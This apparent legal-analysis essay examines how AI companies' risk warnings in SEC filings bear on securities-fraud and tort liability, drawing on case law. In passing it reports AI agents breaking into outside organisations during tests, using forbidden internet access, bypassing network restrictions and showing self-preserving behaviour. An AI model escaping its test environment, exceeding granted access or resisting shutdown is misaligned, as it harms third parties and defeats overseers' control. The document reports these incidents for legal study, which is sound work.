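SEC staff may have influenced the wording. They send comment letters on a company's drafts, but the SEC publishes those letters only after the review. Until then, outsiders can only compare the drafts and guess what the staff asked for.

In Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer who compared the drafts concludes that the staff made Anthropic "say less" about its success. Anthropic removed a boast about the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history, replaced a revenue-per-employee figure based on its current sales rate with one based on past revenue, and added caveats to its other growth measures. The lawyer writes that he doesn't need to see the letters because he has seen the same comments on every growth company's figures for a decade.

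National Law Review uses a similar method more cautiously. It looks for changes that resemble the usual responses to SEC comments, but warns that some reflect new business developments or management's own choices. Its examples are also financial. For instance, a table of Anthropic's contractual obligations stayed blank in every version until November 2, although the company had reorganised its categories in the meantime.

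The method would be weaker still for the safety warnings. A lawyer can recognise a standard SEC comment about revenue because hundreds of companies have received one, but there is no similar body of comments about models that resist shutdown. Anthropic also had its own reasons to revise, because the break-ins by AI agents came to light in July, after the first draft. If it strengthened a warning in August, it could have been responding to the SEC, to the break-ins or to both.

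Press quotations do show one possible change between the September draft and the public filing. The Business Times quotes a warning in the draft that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "harm society and destabilise the geopolitical order". Nolan quotes a longer sentence from the public filing, in which this could happen "both within and between countries" and could also "erode trust". If Anthropic rewrote the first sentence, it made the warning slightly stronger. But Mowshowitz says that much of the filing repeats itself, so both sentences may already have been in the draft.

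### SpaceX, the listed companies and OpenAI

SpaceX's prospectus covers rockets, satellites, a social network and AI in about 38 pages of risk factors. Its warnings about Grok concern more familiar harms than Anthropic's warnings do, some of which had already happened. It told investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry heightened risks, including reputational damage, explicit content, misinformation and non-consensual sexual imagery. SpaceX offers these modes deliberately, to give users more flexibility, whereas Anthropic mostly warned about behaviour it tries to prevent.

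SpaceX also disclosed that authorities in several countries were investigating allegations that people had used its AI products to make explicit images without consent and sexualised content representing children. It faced proposed class actions over similar claims. Zeff and Dave (2026) report in *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* that the company had set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about such images. That figure is more useful to investors than a warning about risks to humanity, because it shows what the company thought the harm might cost.

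The two companies also warned of different hacking risks. SpaceX warned that AI could help attackers who target its systems, and that a cyberattack on its satellites could set off a chain of collisions that leaves whole orbits unusable. Anthropic warned that its own models might help attackers.

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft listed their shares long ago, so they describe their risks in annual reports, under the same SEC rule. Alphabet has warned since its report for 2018 that AI products can raise ethical, technological and legal problems that might damage its brands and reduce demand. In its report for 2024, Meta listed harmful content, misinformation, bias and similar problems as risks, much as SpaceX later did. Microsoft went a little further in its report for the 2024 financial year, writing that poor AI practices by Microsoft or other companies could harm individuals, customers or society.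 Harm to society could equally mean a catastrophe or something much smaller.

OpenAI has not yet made a prospectus public. It filed a confidential draft in June 2026, but by the end of September Altman had signalled that the company would not go ahead with the listing while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times. The rule under which Anthropic's drafts became public on EDGAR applies only when a company proceeds towards a sale, so OpenAI can keep its risk factors confidential as long as it delays its listing.

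## When does a risk warning mislead investors?

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI "could pose" existential risks to humanity. Evan Hubinger, who works there, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. An investor who read only the prospectus before buying shares might feel that the company had withheld his estimate from her. To win in a US court, she would have to show that the prospectus was false or left out something it had to include, and that a reasonable investor would have cared.

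### The rules on prospectuses and fraud

Item 105, the SEC rule on risk factors, also governs how companies present them. A company must write in plain English and give each risk its own heading, according to FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*. The rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any company, and a company that lists them anyway must put them at the end. If the risk factors run past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of at most two pages near the front. Anthropic wrote in its summary that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

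An investor can't sue simply because a company broke Item 105, but she can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. The company is liable if the filing, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that the rules required or that was needed to keep the filing from being misleading. The investor does not have to prove intent to deceive, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), so a company can be liable for an honest mistake. She can also sue the directors and the banks that sold the shares, but they have a defence if they investigated with reasonable care.

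Rule 10b-5 is the SEC's general ban on securities fraud under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It applies to any statement made in connection with buying or selling securities, so it could cover a chief executive's essay as well as a filing. But the investor must prove that the speaker meant to deceive or, in most courts, was at least reckless. The investor must also prove that she relied on the statement and lost money because of it. Suing over Anthropic's prospectus would therefore usually be easier than suing over Dario Amodei's essay about agents seizing the internet.

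### A small chance of losing everything

Both laws apply only to material facts. The leading case on when an uncertain event is material is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic's officers began meeting with Combustion Engineering in 1976. Basic denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, but in December 1978 its board endorsed an offer from Combustion. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued, alleging that the denials had kept the share price down.

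Basic argued that merger talks do not become material until the parties agree on price and structure. The Court rejected this and held that an omitted fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have thought that it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. For an event that may never happen, a court considers both its probability and its importance to the company. The justices dismissed the idea that investors need protection from uncertain news, quoting a lower court's remark that it "assumes that investors are nitwits".

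Stephen Choi, a law professor, describes the test in NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* as probability multiplied by magnitude. Before the offering, press reports put Anthropic's possible valuation at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At the lower figure, a 1% chance of wiping out shareholders is an expected loss of $15 billion, which almost any investor would want to know about. A 0.01% chance is an expected loss of $150 million, which is small for a company of that size. Whether the risk matters to investors therefore depends almost entirely on its probability, which nobody can measure.

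A plaintiff doesn't always need statistics to show that a risk is material. *Securities Risk Disclosure Lessons for Life Sciences Companies* (Windom, Jungman and Smith, 2025) discusses the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano*. The Court held unanimously that a drug company could be liable for not disclosing reports of harm from its product, even though the reports were not statistically significant. An investor could cite the case to argue that expert judgement about AI can be material too. But patients had made those reports about a product already on sale, whereas Hubinger was mostly estimating the danger from systems that don't exist yet.

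Extinction also fits the test badly because materiality concerns a choice between investments, and extinction would not favour one over another. Ervine (2026), in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's "Judgment Day"?*, a post on a securities law blog, asked who could sue in that case. She had searched filings for such warnings and found mostly general language about ethics and reputational harm. A court could more easily apply *Basic* to a disaster that ruined Anthropic but left the stock market working, such as an attack on hospitals followed by lawsuits that no insurer would cover.

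The test also depends on what investors already know. Hubinger posted his estimate on X nearly seven weeks before Anthropic's public filing, and newspapers in several countries reported it. Repeating it in the prospectus would have added little to the total mix of information. Section 11 also bars a claim by a buyer who knew about the omission when she bought the shares. An investor would have a much better argument if Anthropic's board had commissioned its own estimate and kept it confidential.

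### "Could pose" and a 10% estimate

Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with other companies complied with the law. The federal government later sued it, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued under Section 11. The funds argued that the company's opinion was wrong and that it had left out facts investors needed to judge that opinion, but they did not accuse it of lying.

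The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. It gave the example of a chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions have the sharpest picture on the market. If she doesn't know that a competitor has just released a better one, her statement is still true, because she only claimed to believe it. But the Court also gave three ways an opinion can create liability, and sent the case back for the lower courts to consider what the defendant, Omnicare, had omitted.

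A statement of opinion is false if the speaker doesn't hold that opinion. Hubinger's estimate does not show that Anthropic disbelieved its warning, since anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% also thinks that AI could cause it. The same is true of Amodei's 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". The rule would be more useful to critics who suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful. If internal emails showed that Anthropic's directors thought existential risk was a fantasy, the warning would misrepresent their belief. Even then, Anthropic could try to show that an overly gloomy warning had not caused the investor's loss.

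An opinion can also contain a false statement of fact. The imaginary chief executive might say that her televisions are the best because they use a patented technology that competitors lack. If the televisions don't use it, she has misstated a fact, even though she sincerely believes they are the best. Anthropic's sentence about existential risk doesn't rest on such a fact, but other passages in the prospectus contain factual claims that a court could check. For example, Anthropic wrote that its models produce a large and growing share of its code. If that share had been shrinking, Anthropic could not defend the statement by calling it a warning.

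Finally, an honest opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis. A company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" implies that it has looked into the matter. Investors can complain if it never asked a lawyer, or if its lawyers advised the opposite. But they can't expect every fact to support the opinion. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, the company doesn't have to mention the doubts, even if the junior lawyer turns out to be right.

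Hubinger is more senior than a junior lawyer, and his colleague Samuel Marks thinks that senior staff tend to be the most worried. If most of Anthropic's leaders shared Hubinger's estimate, the comparison with a lone dissenter would fail. An investor would still have to explain how the leaders' view conflicts with "could pose", which doesn't imply that the chance is tiny. Anthropic also said that people inside the company have the same concern, and the U.S. Supreme Court requires judges to consider an opinion alongside the hedges and disclaimers around it.

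I think this claim would probably fail.

Investors would have a stronger claim if Anthropic had reassured them that it believed its current models posed little danger, after its own alignment team had advised in writing that the models were dangerous. That would resemble a company ignoring its lawyers' advice. Hubinger's statements would do little to support this claim, because he wrote that the risk from present models is low.

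According to Berman Tabacco's *Supreme Court Holds That Statements of Opinion May Support Claims of Liability*, the investor would also need to identify from the start particular facts about the inquiry the company did or didn't make, or the knowledge it did or didn't have. A company can avoid misleading investors by disclosing the basis for its opinion or by making clear "the real tentativeness of its belief", as quoted in Proskauer's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements*. Anthropic did some of both when it admitted that its safety tests have significant limitations.

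*Omnicare* gives companies a reason to avoid numbers. The Court observed that a chief executive who says she believes she has 1.3 million televisions in a warehouse seems to have checked more carefully than one who says she believes she has enough to meet demand. Investors might likewise assume that a 10% risk of catastrophe in a prospectus came from a detailed study, when no study could justify such precision. A company that published the figure would have to explain that it was a personal judgement.

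But a vague warning can mislead investors when the company has an exact figure. In a June 2026 review of recent cases, the law firm Katten describes a suit against Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles. Hesai warned investors that its margins would fall as it sold more of its cheaper sensors, but it did not disclose how much lower the margins on those sensors already were. In February 2026, a federal court in New York allowed the claim to proceed. Hesai could have found that figure in its accounts, but Anthropic has no comparable source for the probability of extinction, so the case applies more closely to things an AI company can count, such as break-ins by its agents or refusals by insurers.

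Using a defined technical term can expose a company to claims that it misled investors. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) contrasts two sets of legal claims about the self-driving cars of Cruise, a unit of General Motors. A court dismissed the claims over "fully driverless" but allowed those over "Level 4 autonomy" to continue, because it could not tell at that early stage whether the cars met the engineering standard. AI developers use similar scales. If OpenAI told investors that a model fell below its "Critical" level for hacking, investors could compare that statement with the company's own definition.

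### Two sets of figures

New York's case against Exxon Mobil shows how hard it is to prove fraud by comparing what a company tells investors with the figures it uses itself. The state's attorney general sued in 2018, arguing that Exxon had made itself look better prepared for climate regulation than it was. Exxon had told investors that its planning included a "proxy cost" of carbon, which rose to as much as $80 a ton by 2040 in wealthier countries, but its planners often used lower emissions costs for particular projects.

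Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for Exxon in December 2019, after a trial. He accepted that the proxy cost represented the effect of climate policies on worldwide demand for oil and gas, while the lower figures estimated what a particular project would pay for its own emissions. The state also produced no investor who claimed that the disclosures had misled them. It lost even though its main claim, under New York's Martin Act, did not require proof that Exxon intended to deceive anyone.

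Anthropic's August risk assessment and the estimates by Hubinger and Amodei cover different outcomes and periods, so they are even less comparable than Exxon's figures were. A plaintiff who relied on the differences between them would lose, as New York did against Exxon. She would need two estimates of the same danger over the same period, with the lower one in the prospectus. Risk assessments that developers publish under state AI laws may eventually provide such pairs.

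### Warnings about things that have already happened

Investors have had more success when a company warned that something might happen after it already had. In March 2018, Google discovered a flaw in Google+, its social network, that had exposed users' private profile data since 2015. *Triggers and Risks* (Terrell, 2025) recounts that an internal memo predicted "immediate regulatory interest" if the flaw became public, and that management decided to conceal it. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors included a warning that a breach of users' data could harm its business.

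The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, and Alphabet's shares fell. Alphabet argued that a risk factor concerns only the future and that it had fixed the flaw before filing the reports. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the suit proceed. It held that a warning that something "could" happen can mislead a reasonable investor if the company knows it already has happened. Fixing the code did not remove the danger to Alphabet's reputation or the prospect of an investigation.

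The court took a similar view of Facebook in 2023. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook had warned that people might misuse its users' data, without mentioning that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Newspapers had reported part of the story in 2015 and 2016 with little effect on the share price, which dropped only after fuller reports in 2018. The earlier reports therefore did not end the case, and similar publicity might not always protect an AI company. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

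Not every court has agreed. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit, which includes Ohio and Michigan, wrote in a case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands that risk factors are not meant to inform investors of present harms. But Katten's review shows that other courts are closer to the Ninth Circuit. In 2025 the Second Circuit, which includes New York, allowed a suit against the exercise bike maker Peloton to proceed. Peloton had warned that it might have excess inventory when it allegedly already did.

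Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so the Ninth Circuit's rule would probably apply to it. When it filed publicly in October 2026, it knew that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests and had taken unintended actions on government websites. On its own, the summary's statement that models "may behave" in misaligned ways looks like Alphabet's mistake. But Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that its models had bypassed network restrictions and that some had shown self-preserving behaviour. Terrell concludes that a company may need to disclose past events "at least somewhere in the disclosure document", and Anthropic did so for these kinds of behaviour. A plaintiff would have to find a serious incident that Anthropic left out, or show that it substantially understated how serious one was.

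OpenAI's experience raises the harder question of whether a warning can mislead before the feared harm occurs. One of its teams saw an agent using a forbidden internet connection in late May 2026, but the agents did not break into Hugging Face until July. Suppose OpenAI had sold shares in June with a warning that its agents "could" escape from their test environment. An escape of sorts had already happened, though the break-in had not. In a 2025 case about BioVie, a drug developer, a court held that "a risk may materialize before its consequences", as Windom and colleagues report. By the time BioVie warned that poor data could delay a trial, auditors had allegedly told it that its data were probably compromised. The court accepted that a company need not disclose its first faint suspicion. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the May sighting was only such a suspicion, but an agent using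 the internet without permission seems closer to the event itself.

### Silence and forecasts

If a specific warning can mislead, a company might prefer to give none. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a company that stored large quantities of high-sulphur fuel oil but had not discussed an approaching international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel. Its shares fell sharply in 2018 after it announced that customers were renting less storage. Investors sued under the part of Rule 10b-5 that forbids misleading statements, arguing that SEC rules had required the company to discuss the limit.

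The justices ruled unanimously that a pure omission, meaning complete silence on a subject, does not violate that part of the rule, even if the company had a duty to speak. A half-truth can violate it. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake makes a pure omission if he tells his parents nothing about it, and tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert.

If a listed company leaves AI catastrophe out of its annual report altogether, *Macquarie* gives it some protection against investors suing under Rule 10b-5(b), though the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure requirements. Silence is riskier in the prospectus for a company's first public sale of shares, because Section 11 expressly covers the omission of material facts that the company was required to state. Anthropic could therefore have been liable for leaving out a material danger that Item 105 required it to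 discuss, even if its prospectus contained no half-truth.

Congress was also stricter about forecasts in first offerings. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies a safe harbour for forward-looking statements. One way to qualify is to identify a statement as a forecast and attach meaningful warnings about what could prove it wrong. The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings. The usual explanation is that a newly listed company has no record of public forecasts for investors to judge it by, and no established market price reflecting other investors' views.

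Anthropic can still use an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution", under which specific warnings can protect a forecast that turns out to be too optimistic. Katten gives the example of MongoDB, a database company that in April 2026 defeated a suit over slowing growth because it had warned about the particular product and causes. If Anthropic's revenue disappoints because regulators restrict its models, its long list of risks could help it in the same way. Neither this doctrine nor the statutory safe harbour covers a false statement about the present. In February 2026, the Ninth Circuit refused to apply the safe harbour to warnings by the toy maker Funko because they implied that the problems had not yet occurred.

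### Why investors usually lose

In 2024 a federal court in New York observed that decisions upholding fraud claims based on a cautionary risk disclosure are "relatively uncommon". The SEC had sued SolarWinds, a software company, after hackers used its products to reach its customers. The judge dismissed the claims about its risk factors but let the SEC pursue claims about a reassuring security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the whole case in 2025. An AI company that publishes both warnings and reassurances probably also faces more legal risk from the reassurances.

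Warnings can also help show that a company did not intend to deceive anyone. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over Tesla's claims about self-driving technology. According to Pao and colleagues, the court thought Tesla's warnings about the technology's complexity made it less likely that its missed deadlines were fraudulent. The same reasoning would help Anthropic under Rule 10b-5, where intent matters, but much less under Section 11.

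Courts have good reasons not to demand ever more detail. The SolarWinds judge noted that a very specific warning can help attackers, which is a concern for a company describing how its models get round safeguards. Detail can also create a false impression. If a company warns that the price of a material may rise above $5, investors may assume that the current price is just under $5. And a company that fears a lawsuit over every omission will add so many pages that the important risks are hard to find.

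Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* reports that in February 2026 Atkins, who chairs the SEC, called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". He suggested protecting companies that leave out the effects of well-publicised events likely to affect most businesses. A bank might use such a rule to omit a general warning about AI-driven cyberattacks, but it is not clear that the rule would protect a developer whose own models could carry out those attacks. By late November the SEC had not proposed any meaningful litigation reform, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026).

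Omnicare warned the Supreme Court that liability for opinions would make companies stop offering them. Justice Elena Kagan replied, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that if the decision "chills misleading opinions, that is all to the good". Her argument is strongest for opinions that reassure investors. If a company leaves out a frightening opinion, investors may lose useful information. The duty to disclose material risks only partly makes up for that loss, because it does not require the company to publish what its staff privately believe.

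By early December 2026, news outlets had reported no securities suit over Anthropic's offering. Such suits usually follow a fall in the share price, since a buyer whose shares are worth more than she paid has no loss to recover. Under Section 11, investors must sue within one year of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the misstatement or omission, and within three years of the offering.

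## Does warning of a harm make a company liable for it?

Unlike an investor who sues over the warning itself, someone injured by an AI system sues over what the company did, and the warning is only evidence. Suppose a criminal uses a developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because of the outage. The developer had warned the public that its models could help people attack essential services. The patient's family sues the developer for damages.

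### What the patient's family must prove

To win in negligence, the family must prove four things: a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and damage.

Duty is often the easiest of these to prove. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure people, or damage the property of people, whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. A developer that has warned of attacks on hospitals would struggle to argue that one was unforeseeable. The duty is much narrower for purely financial losses. If the same criminal cut off card payments across the city, a shop that lost a day's sales would probably recover nothing, even if the developer had clearly predicted the attack.

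The warning also helps to prove breach, because reasonable care depends partly on which dangers a careful company would have recognised. But a company that foresees a danger is negligent only if it fails to take reasonable precautions. Carmakers, for example, know that people will die in their cars every year, and that knowledge alone does not make them negligent. The family would have to identify something the developer should have done, such as monitoring its users' accounts for signs of hacking. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 report by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey for the research organisation RAND, says that courts usually treat a company's failure to take a precaution common in its industry as strong evidence of negligence. The family could use that evidence whether or not the developer had ever warned anyone.

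The warning does little to prove causation. The family must show that the criminal used this developer's model and would have failed without it, and a general statement about cyberattacks proves neither. They must also connect the death to the developer's particular failure. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, they must show that the test would have led it to fix or withhold the model. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that causation is especially hard to prove when a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), because people can then run it on their own computers and the developer has no record of what they did.

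Courts sometimes make causation easier to prove. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital negligently told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. A federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of harm, and that harm happens, a judge or jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan thinks similar reasoning could help the victims of an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure. He adds that courts tend to be more lenient about causation when the proof of breach is strong, so a warning might help the family indirectly.

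The last element, damage, requires an actual injury. If a developer takes a reckless risk and nothing goes wrong, nobody can claim damages, although people may ask a court to stop the developer beforehand.

### Putting a price on delay

Lawyers often explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away, and later sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). When a precaution reduces the risk without removing it, P is the reduction in probability.

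Suppose that delaying a model's release would cost $20 billion, including what users lose by waiting, and would cut the chance of a $1 trillion harm from 3% to 0.5%. The expected loss would fall from $30 billion to $5 billion. That $25 billion reduction is more than the delay would cost, so a reasonable developer would wait. If the chance was only 2% to begin with, the delay would reduce the expected loss by only $15 billion, and the developer could reasonably release the model without waiting.

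If the developer itself had published the 3% figure, a plaintiff could use it in this calculation, and the developer would struggle to argue that it was too high. But she would also need to know how much the delay would have reduced the risk. If the delay would have cut the risk only from 3% to 1.5%, it would have saved $15 billion and the developer would win.

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would be weak evidence of P. It covers a decade of AI development by every company, whereas P is the chance that one release causes one disaster. He also didn't say how much a delay at Anthropic would help, and it might help very little if other developers carried on. If the plaintiff hired an expert to repeat Hubinger's estimate in court, the judge would first ask whether the expert had reached it by a reliable method.

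Jurors rarely do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they consider what "a reasonably careful person" would have done. A frightening public statement could influence them more than the formula would justify.

### Getting a warning into evidence

Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that someone offers as evidence that its content is true. A company can't use this rule to keep out its own statements. A plaintiff could therefore use Anthropic's prospectus or its chief executive's essay against the company, even if the company didn't think the statement was damaging at the time. Employees' statements are harder to use, especially under California's narrower rule for admitting them.

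Even in California, a plaintiff can use an employee's words to prove something other than their truth. If an engineer emailed the chief executive that a safeguard was failing, the email would show that the chief executive had been told about the problem, whether or not the engineer was right. Hubinger's post could help show that Anthropic knew one of its senior researchers was worried, though it would be weak evidence about any particular model.

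A judge can exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Anthropic would have a good argument for keeping a remark about human extinction out of a trial about one hospital's network.

Courts also bar plaintiffs from using safety measures a company adopted after an accident to prove negligence. So Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's decision to pause some training after the break-in to prove that OpenAI was negligent. But many courts admit a company's investigation of what went wrong, so Hugging Face could probably use OpenAI's report that in May one of its teams had seen an agent on the internet without permission.

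### When knowledge leads to punishment

Courts can award punitive damages to punish a defendant, in addition to compensatory damages for the victim's loss. In California, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages for an injury usually has to show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted despicably and consciously disregarded other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or senior manager must have been responsible for that conduct or have knowingly approved it.

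A chief executive's warning shows that someone senior enough knew of a danger, but not that the company disregarded it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), by contrast, a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. There was evidence that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and knew they could make it safer for a few dollars per car. Knowing about a specific defect and a cheap fix is much worse for a company than knowing that advanced AI could be dangerous.

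Some of Anthropic's statements are more specific. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a week after admitting that it lacked safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model like Mythos Preview. In an announcement that Ramakrishnan quotes, Anthropic admitted that without safeguards, people could use Fable 5 to cause "serious damage", and said that a weaker model would answer queries on some topics instead. Someone injured through a misuse of Fable 5 would want to know how the two models compared and what had changed in a week. Anthropic could reply that it had not disregarded the danger, because it had recognised it and taken precautions.

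Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended a release by arguing that it had no way to reduce the risk of extremely dangerous behaviour. A jury might conclude that the developer should not have released the model at all.

### Bystanders and criminals

A warning can protect a company against liability to its own customers. A customer who knows that an AI agent sometimes deletes files can back them up or choose another product, and she may have agreed to terms that limit what she can claim. But the warning does not necessarily excuse a dangerous design that the company could reasonably have made safer.

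The patient in the hospital had no such choice. She may never have heard of the developer, and she did not agree to its terms or accept the risk in exchange for some benefit. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that the duty of care does not come from a contract, though a contract can sometimes limit it. California's Supreme Court took a similar view of product liability in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), in which a car with an alleged defect swerved into another vehicle. The court thought bystanders might deserve more protection than buyers because bystanders have no chance to inspect the product.

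The developer would also blame the criminal. Most American courts hold a company liable for negligently enabling someone else's crime if the crime was reasonably foreseeable. The developer's warning is strong evidence that it was, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect such acknowledgements to help plaintiffs. The RAND report adds that the novelty of many AI risks could help the defence. Ramakrishnan co-wrote both works and the 2026 article, so they are not independent opinions.

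Even a foreseeable harm may not make a company liable. Some courts have refused to hold gun makers liable for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought liability would be bad for society. Ramakrishnan also imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Any developer could predict that some students will become thieves, but it would be strange to make the developer pay for every theft. The patient's family would have a stronger case if the developer had left out a safeguard that would probably have stopped this particular attack.

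### Liability without negligence

A company can be liable for selling a defective product even if the victim doesn't prove negligence in the ordinary way. Courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida held that a chatbot was a product. The parties later settled.

Many states judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its benefits and comparing it with a safer alternative. This test is close to the one for negligence, so a developer's warning would matter in much the same way as it does in a negligence case. Under another test, the product must be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A warning could help the developer under that test, because people who have heard for years that AI models misbehave may expect them to be less safe.

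Product liability law generally doesn't cover systems that a company never supplied to anyone. OpenAI was testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so Hugging Face would have a better claim in negligence.

The law is strictest about abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. It imposes strict liability, so someone who sets off explosives must pay for the damage however careful she was. Under a widely used definition, the activity must be uncommon and must carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Developers' own statements can help plaintiffs argue that AI meets this definition. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) argues that strict liability suits AI because its creators acknowledge that they don't know what it can do. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence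 would support that argument, at least for a developer that went on to build one.

Courts would probably hesitate to go this far. They usually apply the rule to the person who uses the explosives, not the company that sold them. An activity also stops being uncommon once enough people do it, and Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers. He also doubts that courts could say which capabilities count. A model that attacks power stations without help might qualify, but a model that only finds flaws in complicated code is a less clear case.

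A legislature could avoid these problems by writing its own rule. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes a Rhode Island bill, S0358, that would make developers liable when a model injures someone who wasn't using it, if a human who did the same thing would have been negligent or acted intentionally. The family would then have to show that the model's conduct met that standard, without needing to find a mistake by the company.

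### California's rule on autonomous AI

California has taken a smaller step with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. For example, a developer whose agent hacked a hospital could not escape liability by arguing that the agent chose the target itself.

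The law firm Baker Botts calls the new prohibition "narrow but targeted". Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which contains it, still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The developer could argue that the attack would have happened without its model, that nobody could have predicted it, or that the hospital had ignored known flaws in its software. The patient's family would still have to prove negligence or another ground for liability.

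A developer that has warned of a harm will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Anthropic warned investors about AI systems acting independently, so it could not easily persuade a California jury that nobody could have foreseen such behaviour. It could still argue that the particular way the model caused harm was unpredictable.

Losing the defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented a harm may not matter much to developers. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had used it to answer a claim about a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour. Developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, the company replied that it had tested the model thoroughly before releasing it.

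### Tobacco and asbestos

Critics of AI companies often compare them with the tobacco and asbestos industries, whose leaders also knew their products could kill. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, who ran the asbestos company Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better. Injured workers' lawyers obtained the correspondence in the 1970s and used it to argue that the companies had hidden the danger. Cigarette makers told the public in 1954 that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and kept disputing the link for decades. In 2006 a federal judge found that the major cigarette companies had committed fraud.

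AI companies have warned of the danger themselves, which makes it harder to accuse them of fraud but easier to prove what they knew. Plaintiffs can cite public statements by Altman and Amodei that AI could be catastrophic, without searching old company files. But the tobacco and asbestos companies knew that products already on sale were causing disease, while the gravest AI warnings concern future systems.

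An AI company could warn openly of extinction and still hide an incident. In its first account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI did not mention what its staff had seen in May. The comparison with asbestos would be stronger if executives had deliberately withheld this information, but OpenAI published it five weeks later.

Warnings have protected companies against some people more than others. The United States has required health warnings on cigarette packets since 1966, and many smokers later lost lawsuits because jurors thought they had chosen the risk. Flight attendants who had breathed passengers' smoke could not be blamed in that way. In 1997 the tobacco companies settled the flight attendants' class action by agreeing to pay $300 million for medical research. In 2016 California's Supreme Court held that companies using asbestos owed a duty to workers' families, who could breathe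 in fibres from the workers' clothes. The hospital patient is more like the flight attendants and the workers' families than like a smoker.

### Weil's proposal and its critics

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants AI developers to pay for much more of the harm they risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, and argues for strict liability. He points out that under negligence law, a developer might escape liability even if its engineers knew that its guardrails would probably fail. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that if a model behaves in a way that current science can't predict or prevent, no court can name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take.

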